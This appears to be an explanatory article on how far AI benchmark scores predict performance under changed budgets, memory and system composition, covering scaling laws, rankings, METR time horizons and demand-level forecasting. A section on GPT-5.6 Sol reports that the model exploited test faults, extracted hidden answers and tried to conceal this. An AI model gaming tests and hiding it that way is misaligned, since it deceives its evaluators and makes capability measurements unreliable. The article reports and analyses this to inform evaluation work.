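# Can AI capability and failure be predicted beyond benchmark conditions without a general theory?

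## What a benchmark holds fixed, and what a prediction must assume

In artificial intelligence (AI), a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. The tasks may be school mathematics problems, photographs to label or faulty programs to repair, and the score is usually the share of tasks a system gets right. Developers quote these scores when they release a product, and buyers use them to choose between products.

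*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces benchmarking to a funding problem at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research agency of the US military. DARPA had paid for large promises about machine translation and vision and could not tell whether anyone was making progress. In the late 1980s it adopted a common procedure in which every team works on the same narrowly stated problem with the same public data and is scored on data it has not seen. Much of the progress since then has come from trial and error, larger models and this kind of competition. There is no general theory for working out what a given system will do. Yet systems often work under conditions that differ from their tests, with more time, with notes from earlier jobs or alongside other programs. Researchers disagree about how far anyone can predict success and failure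 under those conditions without such a theory.

### What goes into a score

A *model* is the trained network alone, with its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) fixed. A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and engineers also measure its reasoning in tokens. On its own it can only produce text. To repair a program it needs a *harness*, the surrounding software that gives it tools, manages its context and determines when it stops. Many papers call this a scaffold. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of harnesses on medical tasks, divides the harness into three procedures. One selects what the model sees at each turn, one carries out its actions and updates the record of the work, and one ends the episode. The *system* is the model, the harness, and any memory or other components, as someone uses them together.

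The *protocol* is everything a test holds fixed besides the tasks: the prompt, the tools, the token budget, the memory, the number of attempts and the scoring. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides it into environment, information flow, scoring and verification. Verification means evidence that a system earned its credit in the intended way and not through a shortcut.

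These details can change a score considerably. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write the score as B(M, H), a function of both model and harness. They report that one model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 45.9% of the software tasks in SWE-bench Pro under a standard harness and 55.4% under its developer's own. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, found smaller differences when they ran three other models under three harnesses each on a repaired version of that benchmark. Scores for two of the models varied by less than two points, and for the third by 7.5. The results are not strictly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues took their figures from a public leaderboard, while Dan and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on tasks that most of their systems nearly always solve, which leaves little room for a harness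 to matter. In neither case could anyone have predicted the size of the effect from the model alone. Time limits also affect scores. On another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, closed a 20-point gap between two harnesses running the same model by extending the time limit.

### A bug-fixing agent, in the test and at work

Suppose a company wants to use a bug-fixing agent, a system that works through many steps with its own tools. (The scores here are invented.) The company first tests it on 500 faulty programs. The agent may spend 1 million tokens on each task, it starts every task with no memory of the others, and a single model does all the work. It repairs 400 programs, a score of 80%.

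The company then uses the agent on its own software, where it may use up to 50 million tokens on a bug. The agent keeps notes between jobs, and a second agent reviews each fix before it goes into the product. Two of the models that Dan and colleagues tested used between 1.3 and 3.7 million tokens per solved task, depending on the model and the harness, so a limit of 1 million is tight and 50 million is very generous.

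The score can then be a function of three quantities:

S(t, k, c)

Here t is the *reasoning budget*, the number of tokens the system may spend on a task. The number of *memory updates*, k, counts the changes the system has made to its persistent memory (the text or other state it keeps between tasks). The *composition*, c, is the set of models, tools, memories and agents combined into one system. The test measured S(t₀, k₀, c₀) = 0.80, with t₀ at 1 million tokens, k₀ at zero and c₀ a single model in its harness. The company wants to know S(t₁, k₁, c₁) after 200 jobs, with t₁ at 50 million tokens, k₁ at 200 and c₁ the agent together with its reviewer. This notation holds the tasks and scoring fixed, so a prediction about a different kind of bug would need further assumptions.

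Logically, the measured value puts no limit on the value to be predicted. Even if only the token budget changes, success might stay at 80% however many tokens the agent uses, because it either finds the fault early or never finds it. Success might climb to 95%, because extra tokens allow extra tests. It might also climb and then fall to 60%, because an agent that runs for a long time begins to rewrite code that already worked. All of these curves pass through 80% at 1 million tokens. Testing another 5,000 programs at 1 million tokens would estimate that point more precisely but would not help to choose between the curves.

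Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, connects this difficulty to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. This fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are green, but also the hypothesis that all emeralds are "grue", meaning green if examined before some future date and blue otherwise. The two hypotheses make different predictions about emeralds not examined by that date. Reynolds concludes only that whoever extends a benchmark result must state the rule they used, so that others can inspect it. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the logical form of a benchmark inference as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the measured performance M of a set of models F supports an inference I only together with assumptions A.

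For the bug-fixing agent, one possible assumption is that success never falls as the budget grows. Then S(t₁, k₀, c₀) is at least 0.80, but the size of any gain remains unknown. A second is that memory is harmless, so S(t, k, c) is at least S(t, 0, c) for every k. This rules out a mistaken note that spoils later jobs. A third is that the components act independently, which makes it possible to calculate a score. If the reviewer catches half of all faulty repairs and never rejects a sound one, and the agent then tries once more with the same 80% chance of success, adding only the reviewer raises the score to 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.88. But if the reviewer runs on the same model and misses exactly the faults that the agent missed, the score stays at 0.80, and a reviewer that rejects sound repairs could lower it.

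The company is making all three changes at once, so its prediction needs more than a separate assumption about each. Evidence that a larger budget helps an agent without notes does not show that it helps an agent with 200 notes, some of them wrong. Reynolds makes the general point that good grounds for each of two inferences do not amount to good grounds for making them in sequence. The second study has to start from the conditions in which the first ended, or someone has to supply evidence connecting the two.

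### Averages, single tasks and kinds of failure

When the company asks "Will it work?", it may want to know what share of the next 500 bugs the agent will fix, whether the agent will fix the particular bug holding up a release, or what the agent will do when it fails, and how often.

The average is the easiest of these to predict, because ordinary sampling statistics apply. If the 500 programs are a random sample and the outcomes are independent, the standard error of the score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. On a second sample of 500 from the same source, under the same protocol, the agent would very probably score within five points of its first result. The calculation does not depend on how success is spread over the tasks. An agent with an 80% chance of fixing each bug has the same expected score as one that is certain to fix four bugs in five and certain to fail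 on the fifth, even though only the second agent's individual outcomes are fully determined.

In tests by Dan and colleagues, the model GLM-5.3 solved 96.6% of 642 tasks under one harness and 96.4% under another. Although these averages are nearly identical, it solved 12 tasks only under the first harness and 11 only under the second, so about half of the failures under either harness were successes under the other. Across all their combinations of model and harness, the task accounted for 31.7% of the variance in outcomes, the model for 2.7% and the harness for 0.3%, while 65.0% was variation between runs on the same task. That last figure probably overstates the role of chance. Each combination made only one counted attempt per task, so the figure also includes any particular fit between a system and a task, which a better predictor might pick up. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with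 Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes a line of research on such predictors, called "predictable AI". Its proponents hold that in high-stakes work, knowing where a system will succeed is more valuable than raising its average.

Even the average is only predictable for the same mix of tasks. The agent could score 80% by solving 95% of the Python tasks, which make up two-thirds of the test, and 50% of the Go tasks, which make up the rest. A company that writes mostly Go should expect a success rate much closer to 50%. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) studied this problem in 19 language-model benchmarks in *The Flaw of Averages*. When they cut back the over-represented subjects, the overall scores on the less balanced benchmarks shifted substantially.

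A pass-or-fail score also doesn't record what kind of failure occurred. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, compare a coding agent that fails through a small syntax error with one that fails by deleting an entire branch, a whole line of other people's work. Both receive a zero. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the severity of agent failures as heavy-tailed, meaning that most are benign and a few are catastrophic. A failure that occurs once in a thousand tasks hardly changes the average, and a test of 500 tasks will probably not include one. Average success can also improve without failures becoming less severe. With 50 million tokens, the agent takes many more actions per bug, so it could fix more bugs but also have more chances to delete something. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026)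 therefore treats the severity of failures as a separate dimension, alongside consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions and how well a system recognises when it is likely to fail.

### What the score measures, and where it holds

Two terms from psychology and the social sciences help explain why a benchmark score may not support a claim. A test has *construct validity* when it measures the ability it is meant to measure. A result has *external validity* when it also holds for other tasks, users or conditions.

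*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review, is the largest examination of construct validity in this field. Twenty-nine experts read 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and recorded how each paper defined the ability in question, chose its tasks, scored the answers and argued from the scores. Nearly every paper was weak in at least one of these areas. About 78% defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered evidence that their benchmark was a valid measure. The review omits benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and agreement was moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect)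 on a sample of 46 papers that two people read. It also assesses how well researchers justified their benchmarks, and a poorly justified benchmark may still be a decent one.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. If tests of "reasoning" and tests of "knowledge" measure separate abilities, two reasoning tests should rank the models more alike than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do. Often they did not. One test of social bias ranked the models more as reasoning tests do than as other bias tests do. These results cast doubt on the labels, but not necessarily on prediction, since one score can forecast another when rankings agree across many tests. They do make it risky to assume that an agent will do well on our debugging problem because it scored well on a benchmark labelled "debugging".

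External validity depends on what someone claims. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a tight token limit can be a problem either with the measurement itself or with external validity. A cap of 1 million tokens that stops the agent halfway spoils a measurement of how good it is at fixing bugs in general. If the company instead wants to know how the agent performs with 1 million tokens, the measurement is sound, and the problem arises when someone applies the result to 50 million. The bugs sent to the agent will also change after the test. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) observes that the inputs to a system in use may depend on its own earlier responses and on its users' choices. Programmers who grow to trust the agent may well send it harder bugs.

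### Regularities and theories

The missing assumptions can come from a regularity or a theory. A *regularity* is a pattern fitted to past measurements, with no account of why it holds or where it stops holding. A *theory* derives behaviour from stated properties of a system and specifies the conditions under which the derivation holds.

Suppose the company had tested its agent at three budgets and found success rates of 70% at 250,000 tokens, 75% at 500,000 and 80% at 1 million. The regularity is a gain of five percentage points per doubling. Extending that line about 5.6 more doublings, to 50 million tokens, gives a success rate of 108%. The line reaches 100% at 16 million tokens, so it has to bend by then, but the three measurements don't show where. An S-shaped curve fits the same points to within half a percentage point, cannot exceed 100%, and gives about 95% at 50 million tokens. A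 curve that goes flat just after 1 million tokens also fits them.

As a very small theory, suppose that the agent uses each million tokens for a fresh attempt, that attempts at the same bug succeed independently with probability p, and that the agent always recognises a correct repair. The chance that it fails after n attempts is then (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.8 and n = 50, this is about 1 in 10³⁵, which is too low to be believable, but the assumptions show where the error could be. The agent may fail every attempt at some bugs, so that the attempts are not independent, or it may be unable to tell a correct repair from a faulty one. The company can test for both problems before it uses 50 million tokens on a task.

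Most of what researchers know about the behaviour of large neural networks is of the first sort. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, lists several dependable patterns, such as that more computation tends to improve performance and that models forget old material when developers retrain them on new data. He finds that such predictions typically apply only in closely related settings, whereas the gravity physicists measure on the ground also governs the Moon. He allows for exceptions, the best known of which are *scaling laws*, formulas that relate a network's error at the end of training to its size, data and computation. These have held over many orders of magnitude, but they forecast training error, which is quite different from forecasting whether an agent will fix a given bug.

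The complaint that AI has "no theory" can therefore mean either that nobody can predict anything, which scaling laws refute, or that nobody can say in advance where a regularity stops. Nguyen's account supports the second, weaker claim. He writes that existing theory often fails to specify beforehand the conditions under which a network will generalise or remain reliable. Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. For the bug-fixing agent, the three measured points support a forecast at 1.1 million tokens far better than one at 50 million, but the company has no principled way to decide at which budget in between it should stop relying on them.

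## How well scores predict while the protocol stays the same

The company with the bug-fixing agent had three measurements. AI researchers have far longer records, some covering hundreds of models, and they use them to make forecasts without a theory of why the patterns hold. The successful forecasts are the best argument that measured regularities are enough for prediction without a theory. How often forecasts succeed depends on whether researchers are predicting a model's training error, its place in a ranking, the performance of the next generation of models, or a model's result on one particular task.

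### From training loss to task scores

During training, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its *loss* is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power of the model's size:

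L(N) = (N₀ / N)^α

Here N is the number of weights, and N₀ and α are constants fitted to the measurements. They put α at about 0.076, so a model twice as large has a loss about 5% lower. The same 5% applies whether the doubling starts from ten million weights or from a billion, as long as neither data nor computation runs short. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added the number of training tokens, D, and a floor, E:

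L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

The floor is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data, because nobody can fully predict the next word of a text. The other two terms are the loss added by finite model size and by finite data.

Developers have staked a lot of money on curves like these. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that the company forecast GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much computation. The forecast was accurate, although nobody had derived the curve from the properties of the network.

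But users want correct answers, and the relationship between loss and correct answers is much less regular. Suppose a model must get 20 tokens in a row right to solve a problem, and gets each one right independently with probability q. It solves 12% of such problems when q is 0.90, 36% when q is 0.95 and 82% when q is 0.99. A steady improvement on single tokens can therefore look like a sudden jump in the score. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) identifies a different complication in multiple-choice tests, where the score depends on how much probability the model gives to the specific wrong options as well as to the right one. The loss on ordinary text contains little information about those wrong options.

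According to the GPT-4 Technical Report, OpenAI correctly forecast GPT-4's pass rate on a subset of a programming benchmark from models trained with at most a thousandth of its computation. On another task, extrapolating from earlier models would have been wrong, because larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones and GPT-4 reversed the trend.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examines how common these failures are. Downstream tasks are those a model attempts after training, such as answering exam questions. The paper reanalyzes published results and finds a close, regular relationship between loss and task performance in only 39% of cases. In the rest, scores were noisy, moved in the wrong direction, or stayed flat and then jumped. Apparently harmless changes to the experiment, such as measuring the loss on different text, could change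 the trend completely.

Krajewski and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They fitted a power law directly from training computation to the logarithm of accuracy, without predicting the loss first. This worked well on several popular benchmarks and extrapolated better than the two-step method of predicting the loss and then the accuracy, in which errors compound. But they kept the ratio of training tokens to weights fixed. Averaging over tasks also helps. In *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-training and on Downstream Tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) predicted a model's average error over a set of tasks from experiments that used a twentieth as much computation as training that model.

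These results are compatible. With one training recipe and a well-chosen set of tasks, a developer can forecast a larger model's average score fairly well. For a single task picked in advance, the developer seems to have less than an even chance of finding a usable curve, and the loss alone doesn't show which tasks will have one.

### Rankings that hold when accuracies do not

Perhaps a benchmark can at least predict which of two models is better, if not their scores. The best evidence comes from image recognition. ImageNet is a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) credits it with starting the "deep learning revolution" in 2012, when an eight-layer neural network easily beat the other methods at classifying the images.

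For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a new test set by following the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Existing models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, but models that did better on the old set generally did better on the new one too.

Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) put the ranking to a much harder test in *ImageNot*. They built a dataset about the same size as ImageNet but different in almost every other respect. It had other classes, and they selected its pictures from the web by their captions, without people checking the labels. They then took the main architectures developed for ImageNet over the years, trained each from scratch on the new images and tested it on others from the same collection. The accuracies differed from those on ImageNet, but the order of the architectures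 was the same. Architectures that had improved greatly on their predecessors on ImageNet also tended to do so on ImageNot.

Moritz Hardt, one of the two researchers, concludes that rankings are the main thing a benchmark can contribute to science, and that accuracies are specific to the dataset. Quanta Magazine reports that he considers benchmarks fundamentally broken, though fixable, and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". ImageNot helps explain how they could have been so productive despite their flaws. If methods rank in the same order on very different data, a field that competes on one arbitrary dataset can still select better methods.

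The experiment ranks only ways of building a model, because every architecture learned from the same images before each comparison. Someone choosing between two finished language models is comparing models trained on different text, by developers who may not have prepared equally for the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this preparation *Training on the Test Task*. A developer can do it without cheating, for example by including many exam-style questions in the training data because people will judge models by their exam scores. The resulting lead in the ranking reflects preparation and may disappear on a task for which nobody prepared.

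Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) tried to recreate the conditions of ImageNot for language models. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, they gave 61 models the same training for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. Model rankings that had differed between benchmarks then largely agreed. This suggests that the stability Salaudeen and Hardt found extends to language models when the models have had equal preparation.

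Few buyers can arrange equal practice for the models they compare, and many wouldn't want to, since they will use the product as it comes. When models hadn't had equal practice, Desai and colleagues often found that two tests of the same supposed ability ranked them differently. So if agent A beats agent B by 80% to 70% on a debugging benchmark, the company has some reason to expect A to do better on its own software too. It has more reason if A also leads on several unrelated benchmarks, but it can't tell whether A will fix 75% of the company's bugs or 40%.

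### One number for many benchmarks

A hard benchmark may distinguish between models for only months, because early models all score near zero on it and later models all score near 100%. To follow progress over years, researchers therefore have to combine many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI publishes. Google DeepMind funded the work and employs two of its authors.

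The method gives every model m a capability C and every benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α. It assumes that

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above it 88%. A steeper slope means that the benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, so that a small gain in capability moves the score a long way.

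Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, excluding models with scores on three or fewer. They then searched by computer for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that came closest to reproducing all the scores at once. The equation uses only the differences between capability and difficulty, so the zero point is arbitrary, and they set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older benchmark. GPT-4 came out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The published index uses the same approach with larger numbers.

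A single number per model fits benchmark scores surprisingly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for 81% of the variance on average, although the fit had already used those scores. The exceptions follow a pattern. Several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than their overall capability implied on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better than expected on the image benchmark. A single number can't represent this specialisation, so a company that only cares about programming would do better to look at programming benchmarks.

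The fit uses no dates or information about training computation, but the capability of the best available model still rose in roughly a straight line over time, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). To test this trend as a forecast, Ho and colleagues cut the data off at the start of September 2024 and extended the earlier line. The extended line was slightly too low for the following year. They deliberately chose a difficult cutoff, just before developers began to release *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

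An automatic search for a change of slope found one in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This is consistent with the forecast that came out too low, but the search also reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none. The newer slope has lasted so far. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, with data to December 2025, gives about 15 points a year on the published scale since the change, and Epoch AI's later analysis, with data to September 2026, gives 14. Extending the line at the end of 2025 would have predicted scores close to those of the best models the following summer.

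The relationship with training computation is less dependable. In three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, Ho and colleagues found that capability rose with the logarithm of computation, as scaling laws suggest. The slopes were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, so ten times the computation added about 0.41 units of capability in the first generation and 0.28 in the third. They could not explain the low third slope and were inclined to distrust it. A developer who used the second generation's slope to predict the third would have considerably overestimated the gain from larger models.

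### Task length as a measure of progress

METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI models, measures progress in hours. Kwa and colleagues at METR (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Skilled people first attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. A model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to its successes and failures:

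P(success) = σ(β (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a task takes a person, β is the steepness of the curve, and h is the model's 50% *time horizon*, the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. Reading the same curve at 80% success gives a shorter horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that a horizon is not the time a model spends running. A model with a three-hour horizon may finish a three-hour task in ten minutes, or run all day and fail.

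From 2019 the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, and since 2024 about every four. Most models have landed close to the trend line. METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes and called the result on-trend. But its range for that model was 75 to 350 minutes, which is more than two doublings wide. A model could therefore be many months ahead of the trend or behind it, and one measurement would not be enough to detect it.

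On a graph with an ordinary vertical axis, the Epoch index rises steadily and the time horizon shoots upwards. They look like rival accounts of progress, but the models are largely the same and the difference is mostly in the units. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models that appear in both datasets, and tested it on the rest. The line accounted for 85% of the variance. It converts capability into minutes as follows:

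h = exp(3.69 C − 4.58)

The formula gives a horizon of just under 4 minutes for GPT-4, which scores 1.60, and about 3 hours for GPT-5, which scores 2.65. A difference of 1.05 units in score therefore corresponds to a 48-fold difference in horizon. A steady gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6 each year, doubling it about every four months.

We can't tell from either graph whether progress is really linear or exponential. The size of a unit on the Epoch scale depends on the S-shaped curve the researchers chose, and another curve would space the models differently. An hour is a more natural unit, but it measures how long people take, and nobody has shown that a two-hour task requires twice as much ability as a one-hour task.

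The choice of scale affects how uncertain a forecast looks. Ho and colleagues extended the trend to October 2028 and forecast about 4.4 units, or a time horizon of 17 weeks with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The uncertainty over three years seems small in units, at about two-thirds of one, but it is more than a factor of ten in time horizon. They call this forecast naive and say it would be too high if growth in computation slowed, and too low if AI systems sped up AI research.

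### The measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

A different kind of problem for this regularity appeared in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a new OpenAI model, on its usual software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same harness. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited faults in the test software, extracted answers it was not supposed to see, and tried to hide what it had done.

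METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it scored these attempts. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR usually counts them as failures, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Discarding them removed the data for several of the longest tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a confidence interval that R&D World reports as 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication, but the result is not favorable to the company.

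Changing the scoring rule moves the result from 11.3 to 270 hours, which is about four and a half doublings. At one doubling every four months, that equals about a year and a half of progress.

The figure is so sensitive because it is read off an S-shaped curve. In an invented example, a model's log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time the task length doubles. If the model succeeds on 60% of eight-hour tasks, its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is about 13 hours. If it succeeds on 90% of them, the horizon is about 100 hours. According to Transformer, METR's tasks take people up to about a day, so a strong model's 50% horizon lies beyond nearly all the data, and a few disputed results on the longest tasks change the estimate substantially. METR had already warned in May 2026 that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

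The model had outgrown the tasks, a familiar problem that can be fixed by using longer ones. It had also cheated, which is a bigger problem for anyone who relies on regularities. METR had not changed its rule for scoring cheating. The choice of rule had made little difference to the trend with earlier models, but Sol's result depended almost entirely on it. Nothing in the trend line indicated this change, because it records how long the tasks were but not how the models completed them.

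### Predicting single tasks from their demands

Losses, rankings and horizons all concern averages, but the company also wants to know about the one bug holding up its release. The most developed method for such individual cases is ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). A preprint of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* first described the method and supplies the figures below. Nature published the study on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026).

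The method begins with 18 scales for what a task demands. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning or working out what other people believe, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual the task is, since a model may have memorised a common one, and how much work it involves, since ten easy sums are harder to get all right than one, though they need no more mathematics. Each scale has levels from 0 to 5 and beyond, each with a written description and three examples. As a rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people could solve a task one level higher.

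GPT-4o then read 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and rated each on all 18 scales. To check the ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 and discussed their disagreements. Their agreed ratings matched GPT-4o's well, averaging 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good.

The third step is to give the questions to a model and plot its success rate against the level of demand, one scale at a time. For each level, the plot includes only questions with no higher demand on another scale, so that failing a hard chemistry question with even harder logic does not lower the model's measured chemistry ability. The researchers fit a falling S-shaped curve, and the model's *ability* on that scale is essentially the level at which it succeeds half the time. The 18 abilities form its profile. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and a task demands 0, 4,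 1 and 0, the second demand exceeds the second ability, so the method predicts failure and gives a reason for it.

A model's ability is more stable than its score when the mix of questions changes. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the test's hardest questions would lower that score to below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3. This distinction also helps with arguments over whether AI systems can reason. Microsoft's *ADeLe* notes that one model can score above 90% on an easy reasoning test and below 15% on a demanding one without any change in its capability.

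To make the forecasts, the researchers used a more flexible tool, a *random forest*, which is a large collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts questions by their ratings and predicts the most common outcome among similar questions in its training data. The researchers trained a separate forest for each of 15 models. Each forest took the 18 demand levels and the difficulty of guessing the answer as input, and estimated the probability that the model would succeed.

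Two measures show how good such forecasts are. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 1 means the forecasts separate successes from failures perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance. *Expected calibration error* measures how far the forecast probabilities are from the actual success rates. To calculate it, the researchers sorted the forecasts into ten bands, found the gap between the average forecast and the actual success rate in each band, and averaged the gaps, weighted by the number of questions in each band.

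A forecaster can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose an agent fixes 80% of bugs, and someone forecasts an 80% chance of a fix for every bug. Their calibration error is zero because the forecasts match the overall fix rate, but their AUROC is 0.5 because the forecasts don't distinguish the bugs the agent will fix from those it won't.

The researchers compared their forest with a language model they had trained to predict success from the text of the question, and with a second random forest that used only an average of the question's words. They tested each predictor in three situations. In the easiest, called *in distribution*, the new questions came from the same tasks as the training questions. In the next, the researchers held back entire tasks from training, and in the hardest, entire benchmarks. The table gives AUROC first and calibration error second, averaged over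 the 15 models with more weight on the stronger ones.

| Forecast based on | In distribution | Held-out tasks | Held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.839 / 0.011 | 0.810 / 0.022 | 0.747 / 0.037 |
| Trained language model | 0.840 / 0.043 | 0.788 / 0.075 | 0.692 / 0.121 |
| Average of words | 0.805 / 0.032 | 0.740 / 0.047 | 0.480 / 0.114 |

On familiar tasks, a language model trained on similar questions tells successes from failures as well as the demand levels do, though its probabilities are less accurate and training it took 300 hours on a graphics processor, compared with four seconds on a laptop for the predictor that uses demand levels. The demand levels predict better on unfamiliar tasks because a high demand for logical reasoning means much the same everywhere. Words that signalled a hard question in one benchmark mean something else in another, so forecasts from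 words alone are slightly worse than a coin toss there.

Even so, the demand levels lose about three times as much discrimination on new benchmarks as on new tasks. The researchers offer two explanations. First, the 20 benchmarks cover the possible combinations of demands very unevenly, and some, such as the chemistry benchmark, contain combinations that hardly occur in the others. A random forest predicts from similar past cases, so it has little basis for a prediction when there are none. Second, the battery contains few questions that are hard for the best models, and a forecaster trained on few failures learns little about when models fail. The researchers expect that a broader and harder set of questions would recover most of the loss, which is plausible, but they haven't tested it.

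The loss also differs between models. For GPT-4o, AUROC fell from 0.88 in distribution to 0.83 on held-out benchmarks. For o1, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71, while the calibration error stayed below 0.02. The forecasts for o1 on held-out benchmarks were therefore about right on how often it would fail, but much less accurate on which items it would fail. This is a concern for present use because most leading systems are now reasoning models.

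Microsoft, where some of the researchers work, reports about 88% accuracy in forecasting performance on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The preprint's main results include no directly comparable figure. They give in-distribution AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 for these two models, but AUROC is not the share of forecasts that come true. That share would also have to be compared with a baseline. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always forecasting success for it would have been right 71% of the time.

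Performance on these questions was easier to forecast than performance on most work would be. The researchers excluded tasks with long answers or several valid solutions, questions with doubtful answer keys, and questions on which two automatic graders disagreed. These exclusions are sensible in a study of prediction, but a real bug report is often ambiguous and may have many acceptable fixes.

### Settings that none of these methods vary

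Each method uses results from some cases to predict others, whether from small models to large ones, from one dataset to another, from this year's models to next year's, or from known questions to new ones. The conditions under which the system works stay the same, and none of the formulas includes a term for them.

The reasoning budget is the clearest case. In the ADeLe study, most models could write up to 2,000 tokens per question and the reasoning models up to 16,384, and o1 ran at its "low" reasoning effort setting throughout. A random forest trained on those results therefore describes o1 only at low effort. Ho and colleagues treat each setting as a different model, listing entries such as "o3-high" and "Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64K thinking)". This is a reasonable way to keep records, but their equation then cannot predict how a model will perform at an untested setting. A time horizon also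 depends on how many tokens the model may use. Training loss involves no reasoning budget, since it measures the prediction of one token at a time.

Every question or task starts afresh, without persistent memory, so the number of memory updates is always zero. On composition, the ADeLe study tested models on their own, and METR tested Sol in a single harness. The Epoch index mixes results from different harnesses because many of its scores come from outside sources, but these differences enter the index only as noise. Ho and colleagues list this dependence on test settings as one limitation of their method.

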